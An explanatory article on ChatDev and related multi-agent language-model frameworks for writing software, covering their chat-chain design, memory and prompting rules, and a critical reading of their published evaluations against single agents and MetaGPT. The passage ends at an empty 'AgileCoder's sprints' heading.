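# Teams of language-model agents that write software: ChatDev, its successors and the comparison with human-written programs

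## Language models working as a software team

ChatDev is a program that writes other programs. A user types a short request, such as one for a board game, and several copies of a language model play the staff of a small company, including the chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. They exchange messages until they have produced a program and a user manual. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Brown University and several other institutions released ChatDev in July 2023. Researchers still disagree about whether such a team writes better software than one copy of the same model working alone, and about how either compares with human programmers.

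### Models, agents and frameworks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Given some text, it produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Qian, Cong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, the paper that introduced ChatDev, that code and documents are both sequences of characters. So the same model can write the design notes, the program and the manual.

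Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Companies that sell access to models charge for each token the model reads or writes, and in a long conversation most of those tokens are ones the model reads. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding software has to supply the whole conversation again before each new message. Over 40 messages of 100 tokens each, the model writes 4,000 tokens but reads 0 + 100 + 200 + … + 3,900 = 78,000. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

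An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, with instructions, a record of past messages and sometimes tools. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it assembles the prompts, processes the answers and calls the tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for this code. If the model writes a command, the harness runs it and puts the result into the next prompt.

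*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines these teams formally. Agent *i* is a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*), where *b* is its backbone model, *p* is its role prompt and *τ* is its set of tools. A team is a directed graph whose nodes are the agents and whose edges determine which agent's output goes to which other agent, and under what conditions. Most teams are "homogeneous", meaning that every agent has the same *b*. For example, ChatDev's original experiments used GPT-3.5 for every agent, so the programmer and the reviewer had the same underlying abilities but differed in their instructions, their tools and their place in the sequence.

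Most of that difference comes from the role prompt, a passage of text placed before the conversation that tells the agent what part to play. ChatDev's reviewer prompt describes someone who helps programmers assess source code, fix bugs and make the code more robust. The prompt only changes the text that the model continues, and involves no retraining.

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several agents and fixes who speaks to whom, in what order and about what. According to *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), agents may debate candidate answers, exchange messages according to role, delegate the use of tools, or revise one another's instructions. ChatDev relies on roles. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 studies of such systems, lists ChatDev with MetaGPT, AgentCoder and MapCoder. These frameworks commonly break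 a large job into small ones and give each agent a defined responsibility.

The main alternative to a team of agents is a general-purpose coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which does not need separate programmer and tester roles. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes such an agent as a model that runs in a loop, using tools to read and write files, execute commands and run tests, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

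### How models get code wrong

A program consists largely of functions, named blocks of code that each do one job. It also uses ready-made code from modules, which the programmer brings in with an import statement. Language models make mistakes with both. Qian and colleagues use the term "code hallucinations" for unfinished functions, missing dependencies (outside code that the program needs but does not have) and undiscovered bugs.

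An unfinished function typically has a name and a placeholder where its code should be. In Python the placeholder is "pass", which is valid code that does nothing, so the program may start normally and then fail to respond when the user presses a button. The model may also use a module without importing it, import it from the wrong place, or import one that does not exist. Python then stops with an error, sometimes only when it reaches the faulty line.

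Qian and colleagues classified the faults that ChatDev's agents raised in their conversations. Unimplemented methods (functions that belong to an object) accounted for 34.85% of the reviewer agent's suggestions, and modules that the programmer agent had not imported accounted for another 19.70%. When the tester agent ran the programs, 45.76% of the bugs were "module not found" errors. These percentages cover only the faults that the agents raised, so they exclude any that both the reviewer and the tester missed. Much newer models still make the same kinds of mistake. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a benchmark of code generation in five programming languages, reports incorrect imports in Java and omitted interfaces (sets of functions that other code expects to find) in Go among the weaknesses of its GPT model.

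Ignored requirements are harder to notice than errors that crash the program. One request in ChatDev's experiments was for the board game Gomoku, or five in a row, with a computer opponent of varying difficulty. A program could run without errors yet show a menu of three difficulty levels that all lead to the same opponent.

Qian and colleagues give two reasons why a language model working alone can fail when asked for a whole program. The request is too vague to guide the model through the many small decisions involved, and nobody questions its answer. ChatDev therefore splits the work into subtasks and has two agents discuss each one.

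### The waterfall model, and two ways to check code

ChatDev borrows the order of its subtasks from the waterfall model of human software development, in which a team completes the design before it writes the code, and completes the code before it tests. Each phase passes its results to the next, and work flows mostly in one direction. ChatDev adds a fourth phase, documentation.

The waterfall model has a mixed reputation among human programmers. People usually trace it to a 1970 article by Winston Royce, who thought the plain sequence of phases was risky because testing comes only at the end, when design mistakes are hard to fix. Clients also tend not to know what they want until they see working software. Many teams now prefer short repeated cycles, though the waterfall still suits projects with stable requirements. It is also practical for language models because every phase ends in text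 that can go into the next agent's prompt.

ChatDev's testing phase has two parts. In peer review, an agent reads the source code and looks for problems without running the program (static checking). In system testing, the program runs and the error messages go back to the programmer agent (dynamic checking).

Reading code can reveal an empty function or a missing feature in a program that starts without trouble, but it is much less reliable for finding faults that depend on exact names matching across many files. In *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems*, Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues (2026) had agents write new versions of 12 Java projects from written requirements, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. One team, which they built with ChatDev 2.0, included an assessment agent that compared the code with the requirements by reading alone,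 for up to ten rounds. Of the classes (Java's basic units of code) that this team produced, 40% compiled straight away, meaning that the computer could translate them into a form it can run, compared with 31% for GPT-5 on its own and 22% for a team with no assessment. Donato and colleagues explain that most of the team's classes still did not compile because the loop never received the compiler's error messages, so it had no systematic way to find missing imports or mismatched function definitions.

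Running the code exposes crashes but can miss errors of logic. For example, a Gomoku game that declares a winner after four stones in a row, instead of the required five, produces no error message. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an interpreter, the software that executes Python code, can struggle with fine-grained logical faults. ChatDev lets a human client describe such faults in ordinary language.

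### From CAMEL to ChatDev

The role-playing method came from *CAMEL*, a 2023 paper by Li, Hammoud and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. They wanted to know whether a second agent could replace the human who normally steers a chatbot through a long task. In their main example, a person supplies two roles and one idea, a trading bot for the stock market. One agent turns the idea into a specific task, which is to build a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades on their mood. An agent playing a stock trader then gives instructions one at a time, and another playing a Python programmer answers each with a solution. The conversation starts with installing the necessary Python libraries, moves on to the import statements, and continues without further human help.

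The two models did not reliably keep this up. Sometimes the programmer started giving orders and the trader obeyed. At other times an agent repeated the instruction it had just received or said it would do something and then did not, or the two agents kept exchanging thanks and goodbyes. The role prompts therefore include rules such as "Never flip roles!", and the harness ends a conversation when the agents swap roles or when three rounds pass without an instruction. It also limits conversations to 40 messages because reading costs grow as described above.

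Li and colleagues then compared the two agents' solutions with single answers from GPT-3.5, the model that powered both agents. On 100 general tasks, human judges preferred the two-agent solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single answer in 10.4%, and called the rest a draw. On 100 programming tasks, the two-agent solution won 76% of the time, but the only judge was another model, GPT-4. Li and colleagues did not use human judges for these tasks because people find code hard to assess without running it.

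This result is weaker evidence for teamwork than it appears. GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each two-agent conversation into the final solution that the judges saw, while the single answer came directly from GPT-3.5. The team also had a long conversation to reach its solution, while the single model had one attempt. A fairer test would compare the team with a single agent that uses the same model and a similar number of steps.

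ChatDev used CAMEL's prompting method but expanded the two roles to those of a company. Its 70 test requests also came from CAMEL's collection of tasks. According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, ChatDev could complete the software development process "in under seven minutes at a cost of less than one ...". The body of the paper compares this with the weeks or months of a conventional development cycle.

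Tech Newsday's *AI bots develop software under minutes for $1* (2023) repeated those two figures on September 13. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbots built software in under 7 minutes for less than $1* (2023) followed two days later, drawing on a Business Insider report. The Inquirer article said that the programs were simple, far below ordinary office projects, and the ChatDev paper supports this, giving an average of about 132 lines of code per program. But the article misread 86.66% as ChatDev's "accuracy rate". Qian and colleagues had installed what each program needed and started it, and 86.66% is the share that executed without failure. It does not measure whether the programs did what the requests asked. It also cannot be a share of all 70 programs, since 60 out of 70 is 85.7% and 61 out of 70 is 87.1%.

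### What "as good as a human program" can mean

The slip from "it runs" to "it is accurate" is easy to make, because people compare programs in at least four ways.

The weakest claim about a generated program is that it runs. Researchers measure this as executability, the share of programs that start and run without an error, whether or not they do what the user wanted.

A stronger claim is that the program meets its requirements. Checking this requires a specification, which is a written statement of what the program must do, and tests derived from it. The results depend heavily on how strict the tests are. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, gave coding agents a requirements document and an empty folder, hid the tests until the agent submitted its work, and counted a project as solved only if every test passed. The best of 18 combinations of model and harness solved 15 of 17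 projects. Donato and colleagues used a much looser measure, asking a model which intended behaviours of the original projects also appeared somewhere in the new code. For the team with the assessment agent, the model found 78% of them, although only 40% of that team's classes compiled. Donato and colleagues warn that this measure shows which requirements the code addresses, not whether it fulfils them. In *PolyCodeEval*, ChatDev with a Claude Sonnet backbone had a build rate of 56.9% on whole projects but a full pass rate of only 17.2%, so a program that builds may still be far from correct.

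The "less than one dollar" cost covers the tokens and the images that ChatDev generates, but not the time of the person who writes the request, tries out the program and repairs it. If the program needs a week of repairs, the total cost is no longer low. A fair comparison with the cost of human-written software requires both processes to end with the same product.

The last quality is maintainability, which is how easily someone can understand, correct and extend the code later. A program can pass every test and still be so tangled that the next change breaks it. Running the program does not reveal this, so researchers have to examine the structure of the code or watch what happens when people try to change it.

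### Three views

The first view is that specialised teams write better software. Qian and colleagues make this case for ChatDev, arguing that each agent gets a small, definite task and that a second agent in a different role can catch what the first one missed.

Others, however, believe that one agent does as well with less computation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* argues that a single agent can take all the roles in turn within one conversation because every role uses the same underlying model. The computer then doesn't have to process the shared text again for each role.

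On the third view, either one produces a draft that people must finish. Donato and colleagues found that their agent teams captured the main features of a project but only partly handled errors and unusual cases. They describe the result as a skeleton for developers to expand.

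## How ChatDev turns a request into a program

ChatDev's agents talk in pairs. In each conversation, one agent, the instructor, gives instructions, and the other, the assistant, responds with proposals until they agree on a result. The software then passes the result to the next pair. Qian and colleagues call this sequence of conversations the chat chain. Ordinary code sets the order before the request arrives, so the agents have no influence on who talks next.

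An appendix to the 2023 paper prints shortened excerpts from the conversations for the request "design a basic Gomoku game", which is simpler than the version with a computer opponent mentioned earlier. The names in the code change from one excerpt to the next, so the excerpts may come from more than one run.

### From the request to a design

The chief executive asks the chief product officer what form the product should take. The product officer proposes a desktop application so that players can see the board and use a friendly interface. The chief executive agrees, and the conversation closes with an end marker followed by "Desktop Application", which is the result that later agents receive.

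Next the chief executive asks the chief technology officer for a programming language. The chief technology officer suggests Python with Pygame, a library for writing games, and the conversation ends with the marker and the word "Python". There was little choice of language, because the instruction about the form of the product already required it to be feasible in Python. The agreed result leaves out Pygame, and the programmer later uses Tkinter, a library for windows and buttons.

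In another design conversation, the instructor asks for three "fantastic ideas" to make the game more creative. The assistant suggests themes for the board, avatars for the players and special moves. The two agents then start planning work for an imaginary office, including assigning a development team, allocating resources and setting milestones. One compliments the other on a thorough approach, but neither sends the end marker.

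ChatDev handles such cases with a procedure that Qian and colleagues call self-reflection. It starts a new conversation, supplies the record of the old one and asks for a summary of the conclusions. Here the summary lists the same three ideas, but with "special moves" changed to "power-ups and special moves", so the procedure can change a decision while recovering it. ChatDev used self-reflection 1.24 times per program on average. None of the three ideas appears in the parts of the code and manual that the paper shows.

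These conversations are meant to make a vague request specific, but they seem to do so only in part. Across the 70 test requests, the agents exchanged an average of 45.6 messages per program, but only 34.4 when the request was abstract. The programs for abstract requests were also shorter, about 111 lines of code compared with 132 overall, and often just printed text instead of providing a working interface. Qian and colleagues advise users to spell out the features and rules they want.

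### From the design to running code

The chief technology officer now tells the programmer to write the game as several Python files with a graphical interface. The programmer must first list the main classes (blocks of code that group data with the functions that use it) and say what each is for. It lists one for the board, one for the flow of the game and one for the window.

The code for the game stores the board as 15 rows of 15 zeros. When a player chooses an empty cell, the program writes that player's number, 1 or 2, into it and checks for a win or a full board. It finds the next player by subtracting the current player's number from 3. The code for the window is less complete, because its function for the end of the game contains only "pass", a placeholder that does nothing.

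The programmer then works with the art designer and lists six pictures that the window could use, including the board, a mark for each player and a message for the winner. The designer creates them with a separate text-to-image model, and the programmer changes the code to load them. The function for the end of the game is still empty.

In code review, the reviewer has to name the most important problem and explain how to fix it. It picks two unfinished functions, one that should find a winner and one that should check whether the board is full. For the first, it tells the programmer to look for five stones in a row, column or diagonal. The programmer sends back a new file in which the winner function, as printed, searches the rows and columns but not the diagonals. The full version may have included them. If it did not, a player with five stones on a diagonal would not win, and the test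 that follows would not reveal this, because it looks for errors that stop the program.

That test begins with Python crashing at line 19 of the main file because the name "GomokuGame" is not defined. The tester explains that the program uses a class it has neither defined nor imported, and the programmer sends a corrected file. A closing message then praises the code and reports that it passed. The printed correction imports a class called "GameBoard" and never mentions "GomokuGame", so the excerpt does not show which change removed the error.

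In the last two conversations, the chief technology officer asks the programmer for a list of the packages that a user must install, and the chief executive asks the product officer for a manual. The manual's instructions are to install everything on the list, start the main file and click on empty cells until someone has five in a row. The list has six packages, including pandas, for data analysis, and Requests, for fetching web pages. A basic board game needs neither. The list also includes Tkinter, which normally comes with Python. Python's package installer cannot download it under that name, so the installation command in the manual would normally fail.

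### The chat chain in symbols

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatDev*, the version of the paper published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, define the chain formally. In slightly simplified notation:

- *C* = ⟨*P*₁, *P*₂, …⟩. The chain *C* is a sequence of phases.
- *P* = ⟨*T*₁, *T*₂, …⟩. Each phase *P* is a sequence of subtasks.
- *T* = σ(*D*(*I*, *A*)). Each subtask *T* consists of a dialogue *D* between an instructor *I* and an assistant *A*, and the function σ extracts the solution from it.
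- *D*(*I*, *A*) = ⟨*I* → *A*, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩, repeated. The instructor sends an instruction (→) and the assistant returns a proposed solution (⇝), until they agree.

In the conversation about the programming language, *I* is the chief executive, *A* is the chief technology officer, and σ reduces everything they wrote to the one word "Python". σ is simple when the agents follow the rules. In the 2023 version, the software looks for the end marker, and in the 2024 version, the assistant starts its message with a solution marker once the two agents agree. If no marker appears, ChatDev falls back on self-reflection.

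Splitting the work this way also lets the user see where a mistake came from. If the finished game has the wrong kind of interface, the user can read the conversation in which the agents chose it.

### What the agents remember

Before each message, ChatDev has to decide what the agent will read. Within a phase, the agents read the whole conversation so far, which the 2024 paper calls short-term memory. After *t* rounds the record is

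*M*ₜ = ⟨(*i*₁, *a*₁), (*i*₂, *a*₂), …, (*i*ₜ, *a*ₜ)⟩,

where *i* stands for an instruction and *a* for the answer to it. The next round is

*i*ₜ₊₁ = *I*(*M*ₜ) and *a*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *i*ₜ₊₁).

In words, the instructor reads the record and writes a new instruction. The assistant then reads the record and that instruction and writes an answer. The software adds the instruction and the answer to the record. Li and colleagues had used essentially the same equations for the two agents in CAMEL.

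The first instruction of the next phase contains the new role prompt and the solutions of the earlier phases, σ(*M*¹), σ(*M*²) and so on, but not the record. These solutions make up the long-term memory. Qian and colleagues leave out the record because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, and because a long record full of abandoned proposals and compliments may distract it from the current task.

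A rough calculation from the 2023 averages shows that the saving can be large. The model wrote about 11,600 tokens per program over about 46 messages, or about 250 tokens per message. In one continuous conversation, it would have had to read 250 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 45), or about 259,000 tokens, compared with the roughly 36,900 it actually read.

Part of that difference comes from a separate rule for code. Each time the programmer changes the program, ChatDev drops the old version from the record, so the agents see only the latest one. Qian and colleagues call this version evolution. The average program went through about 13 changes, and one went through 42. Without the rule, the agents would have had to read many nearly identical copies of the same files, and could have copied a line from an outdated one.

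The drawback of passing on only the solutions is that a later agent cannot see why earlier agents decided something or what they rejected. Losing Pygame did no harm here, since Tkinter is good enough for a board game. But if the chief technology officer had chosen a library for a reason that mattered to the user, the programmer would have had no way to know that reason.

### Inception prompting

The agents need instructions on how to hold a conversation as well as on what to build. ChatDev takes the conversational instructions from CAMEL, where Li and colleagues call the method inception prompting. People write only the prompts that start a conversation. After that, each agent's message is the prompt for the other, so a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

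The two role prompts are nearly symmetrical. Each contains the task, both roles, the message format, the stopping condition and a list of things to avoid. Li and colleagues wrote many of the lines in response to faults they had seen in conversations between agents.

To prevent role flipping, both prompts name both roles and forbid the agents to swap them. The assistant's prompt also forbids it to give instructions, and the instructor's prompt tells it to give one instruction at a time and not to ask questions.

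The assistant must begin every answer with the word "Solution", give something specific, and end with "Next request", which returns the turn to the instructor. This rule is meant to prevent empty promises, which Li and colleagues call "flake replies". Repeating the instruction also breaks the rule, because the assistant must supply a solution that completes it.

The instructor's prompt requires a message containing only a fixed marker once the task is complete, to stop the agents from endlessly exchanging thanks and goodbyes. In some of CAMEL's conversations, the agents wrote that they were stuck in a loop but still did not get out of it.

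A prompt makes such faults rarer but cannot rule them out, because the model may not follow every instruction. ChatDev's agents still sometimes thanked each other repeatedly after making a decision. Qian and colleagues found that this had little effect on the programs, since self-reflection could recover the decision from the conversation. The software also limits the number of rounds, regardless of what the agents write.

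### Communicative dehallucination

Li and colleagues warned that an assistant should not ask questions, because questions can lead to role flipping. ChatDev deliberately uses this reversal by having the assistant ask the instructor for missing details before answering. The 2024 paper calls this rule communicative dehallucination, and the 2023 paper describes an earlier form called "thought instruction".

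Without the rule, for example, the reviewer of a Gomoku game with unfinished functions tells the programmer to implement all unimplemented methods. The programmer then has to work out which methods these are while writing code. It may miss one, or fill in a function that was left empty on purpose because other code was meant to supply the content.

With the rule, the programmer first asks which methods are unfinished. The reviewer names "check_winner" and "is_board_full" and describes what each should do. The two then return to their normal roles. The reviewer tells the programmer to write both functions, and the programmer sends the new file.

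In the notation above, an ordinary exchange is ⟨*I* → *A*, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩. With the rule it becomes

⟨*I* → *A*, ⟨*A* → *I*, *I* ⇝ *A*⟩, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩.

The inner pair of brackets marks the reversal, in which the assistant asks and the instructor replies. This exchange can repeat several times before the assistant answers the original instruction. In the 2024 paper's example, the assistant asks for the exact names of an outside package and the class it needs from it. Many of the errors that stop ChatDev's programs involve such names.

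ChatDev applies the rule when the programmer completes unfinished code and during review and testing. For testing, Qian and colleagues first sent the programmer only Python's error messages, but found that its changes did not always follow from them. The tester now locates and summarises the bug, and the programmer receives that summary along with the error message.

In the review example, both agents run on the same model and read the same code, so the reviewer has no information that the programmer lacks. The rule works by adding the name and description of each unfinished function to the text just before the programmer's answer. Qian and colleagues compare it to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. A single agent could also list the unfinished functions before filling them in, so a benefit from this rule does not by itself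 prove that a second agent is necessary. The error message in testing does give the model new information, because it comes from running the program.

### When the agents stop, and what they catch

In the 2023 version, the programmer has up to five attempts to complete the code, the reviewer can propose changes in up to five conversations, and the program goes through at most five tests. If it fails all of them, ChatDev rebuilds the whole program from scratch. Programs took an average of 1.4 development cycles, with a maximum of five.

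The 2024 version has a simpler rule, which ends a subtask when two code modifications in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation. The first condition saves money when the agents have nothing more to add, but the unchanged code may still be wrong. If neither agent notices that the diagonals are missing, the programmer will return the same file twice and the review will end.

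The faults that the agents do notice are mostly simple. In 2023 Qian and colleagues counted nearly twenty kinds of problem in review and more than ten in testing, including these:

| Stage | Problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Methods not implemented | 34.85% |
| Review | Modules not imported | 19.70% |
| Review | Possible duplicate categories | 3.03% |
| Review | Infinite loops | 1.52% |
| Review | Unused classes | 1.52% |
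| Testing | Module not found | 45.76% |
| Testing | Wrong use of an object's attributes | 15.25% |
| Testing | Unknown option in a function call | 15.25% |
| Testing | Window set up incorrectly | 5.08% |
| Testing | Missing file | 1.69% |

These percentages probably come from small counts. All the review figures are multiples of 1/66, and all the testing figures are multiples of 1/59. The simplest explanation is that Qian and colleagues counted 66 suggestions and 59 errors, which is less than one of each per program. If so, the reviewer pointed out unimplemented methods 23 times and infinite loops once. The order of the common problems is probably reliable, but the percentages for rare ones could easily differ in another set of programs.

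Most of the common problems also leave a visible sign, such as the placeholder in an empty function or the error message that names a missing module. A game that ignores diagonals produces neither, so the mistake is harder to notice.

### The 2024 version and later changes

The two papers describe somewhat different systems under the same name:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | Design, coding, testing, documentation | Design, coding, testing |
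| Subtasks | Product type, language, code writing, code completion, images, review, system testing, package list, manual | Design, code writing, code completion, code review, system testing |
| Roles | Chief executive, product and technology officers, programmer, designer, reviewer, tester | Chief executive and technology officers, programmer, reviewer, tester |
| Questions before answers | Thought instruction | Communicative dehallucination |
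| Limit on a subtask | Five attempts at completion, review or testing | Two unchanged modifications or ten rounds |

The 2024 paper concentrates on the program and leaves out the pictures and the manual, so its times and costs do not cover quite the same work as those in the 2023 paper. Unlike the 2023 paper, it also compares ChatDev with other systems and removes parts of ChatDev to see what each contributes.

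The order of the conversations is fixed in both versions. In *Think-on-Process*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who include ChatDev's first author, Chen Qian, argue that this is too rigid because different projects need different steps. Their system uses a language model to propose several sequences of phases for a request, and ChatDev then carries them out. The system records how often each sequence leads to software that compiles, and uses the successful ones to guide new proposals. Because a single run can succeed or fail by chance, it also retries sequences that have mostly failed or that it has rarely used. This freedom led to new mistakes, as the model could put testing before coding or invent a meaningless phase such as "UsernameSet".

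Users can now set the order themselves. OpenBMB, the open-source group that publishes ChatDev, released *ChatDev 2.0* on January 7, 2026. It is a general platform on which users draw their own agents and connections on a screen, for tasks that include charts and research reports as well as software. The original virtual company is one of its ready-made workflows, and the old code remains available separately. A result obtained with ChatDev 2.0, such as that of Donato and colleagues, may therefore come from a team whose roles and rules are quite different from those of the team that built the Gomoku game.

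## The case for a team of specialised agents

Software companies divide work among specialists, and the builders of agent teams expect the same arrangement to help language models. According to *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026), the benefits are that developers can tune each agent for one task and upgrade it without changing the others, agents can work in parallel, and each brings its own perspective. Of the 114 studies Rasheed and colleagues reviewed, only 29 gave reasons for using agent teams. Twelve mentioned better performance and nine mentioned handling complex tasks.

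The argument for a team starts with the difficulty of writing a whole program in one answer, where an early choice, such as how to store the board in a Gomoku game, constrains the code that follows. An agent that only has to write one missing function makes fewer decisions, and its answer is easier to check.

A second agent can then check the code. Suppose a program needs 20 functions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. All 20 will be right in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of programs. If a reviewer finds and repairs half of the faults, each function is right 97.5% of the time, and the share of faultless programs rises to 60%. This assumes that the reviewer breaks nothing and can find faults that the programmer missed. Two copies of one model may overlook the same faults, but reviewing finished code is a different task from writing it, so the reviewer may still find some that the programmer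 missed.

Giving agents roles is supposed to help because the model was trained on text by interface designers, testers and security specialists, and a plain request barely indicates whose knowledge it should use. A prompt that describes a careful reviewer makes a careful review more likely.

### The 2024 evaluation

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on SRDD, a set of 1,200 software requests. A language model generated the requests from existing software descriptions, and people guided their revision. The requests cover education, work, life, games and creation, with 30 in each of 40 subcategories. Every system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

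ChatDev had two competitors. GPT-Engineer is a single agent that writes the whole program in one step, and MetaGPT is another team of agents. Qian and colleagues thought it impractical to write tests for so many kinds of interactive software, so they used four general measures:

- Completeness is the share of programs that contain no placeholder code.
- Executability is, as before, the share that run.
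- Consistency is the similarity between the request and the code. A model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. For embeddings *u* and *v*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
- Quality is the product of the other three.

For ChatDev, quality is 0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953.

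| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.5022 | 0.3583 | 0.7887 | 0.1419 |
| MetaGPT | 0.4834 | 0.4145 | 0.7601 | 0.1523 |
| ChatDev | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |

ChatDev's quality score is about 2.6 times MetaGPT's. Its scores are higher by a factor of 1.16 for completeness, 2.12 for executability and 1.06 for consistency, so most of the lead comes from its programs being more likely to run.

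Qian and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to choose the better program from each of a series of pairs. People preferred ChatDev's program to GPT-Engineer's in 90.16% of comparisons and to MetaGPT's in 88.00%. GPT-4 chose ChatDev's less often, in 77.08% and 57.08% of comparisons respectively. People's preference may have been stronger because they tried to run the programs, and more than half of the competitors' programs failed to run. ChatDev's agents also tended to add features nobody had requested, such as a graphical interface or a harder game level, which a judge may like even if a client with a fixed specification would not.

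### What the scores leave out

None of the four measures tests whether a program works correctly. The Gomoku game that ignores diagonals would count as complete and executable, and its code would resemble the request.

Consistency adds little to the comparison, because all three systems score between 0.76 and 0.80. The quality score is not the share of good programs. Multiplying completeness by executability gives 0.49 for ChatDev, but the share of its programs that were both complete and executable could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56, depending on how often incomplete programs also failed to run.

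The single agent, GPT-Engineer, also used far fewer tokens and much less time, at about 7,200 tokens and 16 seconds per program compared with about 22,900 tokens and 148 seconds for ChatDev. GPT-Engineer could have made three attempts and kept one that ran, while still using slightly fewer tokens than ChatDev. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.3583, at least one would run in 1 − 0.6417³, or 74%, of cases. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that fails on a request once is likely to fail on it again. Still, extra attempts could have closed much of the gap in executability.

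Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with two other automatic systems but not with human-written programs, so their results do not show how it compares with a human team.

### Which parts of ChatDev matter

To find out where the improvement came from, Qian and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system and measuring what changed. They stopped the chat chain after different steps, and separately removed communicative dehallucination and the role descriptions.

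| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after code writing | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Stop after code completion | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Stop after code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| Full chain, including testing | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| No communicative dehallucination | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
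| No roles | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

The quality scores in the last two rows are slightly lower than the products (0.3152 and 0.2313) of the other columns, but the differences are too small to change the ranking.

Code completion raises quality by 0.118. Code review adds only 0.003, although the agents exchanged most of their messages there. Testing adds 0.024.

Review improves this measure so little because it makes more programs run but leaves fewer of them complete. Completeness falls from 0.6250 after code completion to 0.5750 after review and 0.5600 after testing. This counts against the claim that a second agent catches what the first one missed, since unimplemented methods were the reviewer's most frequent complaint. Completeness may fall because the programmer sometimes reduces a function to a placeholder when it sends back a whole file to fix a fault elsewhere.

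Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Qian and colleagues describe their main results as averages over all tasks, but every completeness and executability score for ChatDev is a multiple of 0.005, which would be very unlikely with 1,200 programs but expected with 200. If there were 200, the number of complete programs fell from 125 to 112, and the margin of error on each percentage of complete programs is about seven percentage points.

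The first row shows that 77% of ChatDev's programs ran before any review or testing, more than twice GPT-Engineer's share. Most of ChatDev's lead in executability must therefore come from something earlier, such as the design conversations or the wording of the prompts.

The prompts may also explain the result for roles. Removing the role descriptions reduced quality more than any other change, from 0.3953 to 0.2212, and Qian and colleagues take this as evidence for multi-agent cooperation. But they explain that the programmer's role included the instruction "prefer GUI design" (graphical user interface), and that without it the programmer wrote programs that work only through typed commands. Similarly, a reviewer told to look carefully for bugs found more of them than a reviewer without a role, which gave general advice.

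A user could give both instructions to one agent. The experiment shows that detailed prompts help, but it used the same sequence of conversations with and without roles, so it does not measure the value of separate agents. A better test would put all the role instructions into one agent's prompt and have that agent work through the same steps.

It is also unclear why removing roles made so many programs fail to run, since a command-line program is usually simpler than a graphical one. Some may have stopped with an error because they waited for input that an automatic check did not provide. If so, part of the drop would come from how Qian and colleagues ran the programs.

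### MetaGPT's documents

ChatDev's agents make decisions by chatting, and Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) considered this a weakness. In *MetaGPT*, they compare a chain of chatting agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. They also wanted to avoid idle conversation, such as one agent asking another whether it has had lunch. MetaGPT's agents instead exchange documents in fixed formats, following a standard operating procedure like those companies use to set out who hands what to whom.

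The product manager agent turns the request into a requirements document with short descriptions of what users want to do. The architect uses this document to produce a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between parts of the program and a diagram of the order in which those parts call one another. The project manager divides the work into tasks, engineers write the code, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests.

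In MetaGPT, all documents go into a shared pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect, for example, needs the requirements document but has little use for the test reports. An agent starts work once every document it depends on has arrived. ChatDev's agents lost the recommendation to use Pygame between two conversations, whereas a later agent in MetaGPT can look up such a detail in the original document if the earlier agent wrote it down.

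Agents that worked from documents still needed to run the code. In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed the code by reading it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent write and run unit tests, which check individual functions, and repair the code up to three times. This raised the score on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, by 5.4 percentage points.

Using GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 87.7% of the MBPP tasks and 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. These are pass@1 scores, the share of tasks that a system solves with a single submitted answer. Hong and colleagues also collected 70 tasks that called for larger programs, but used only seven of them to compare MetaGPT with other frameworks. They concluded that MetaGPT produced more coherent programs than chat-based teams.

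In the later ChatDev evaluation, Qian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed ChatDev's higher score to the freedom of its conversations, whereas MetaGPT uses instructions that people write in advance. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using chat rather than documents, because the two systems also have different roles, prompts and steps. An experiment could isolate it by keeping those the same and changing only the form of the messages.

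### AgileCoder's sprints

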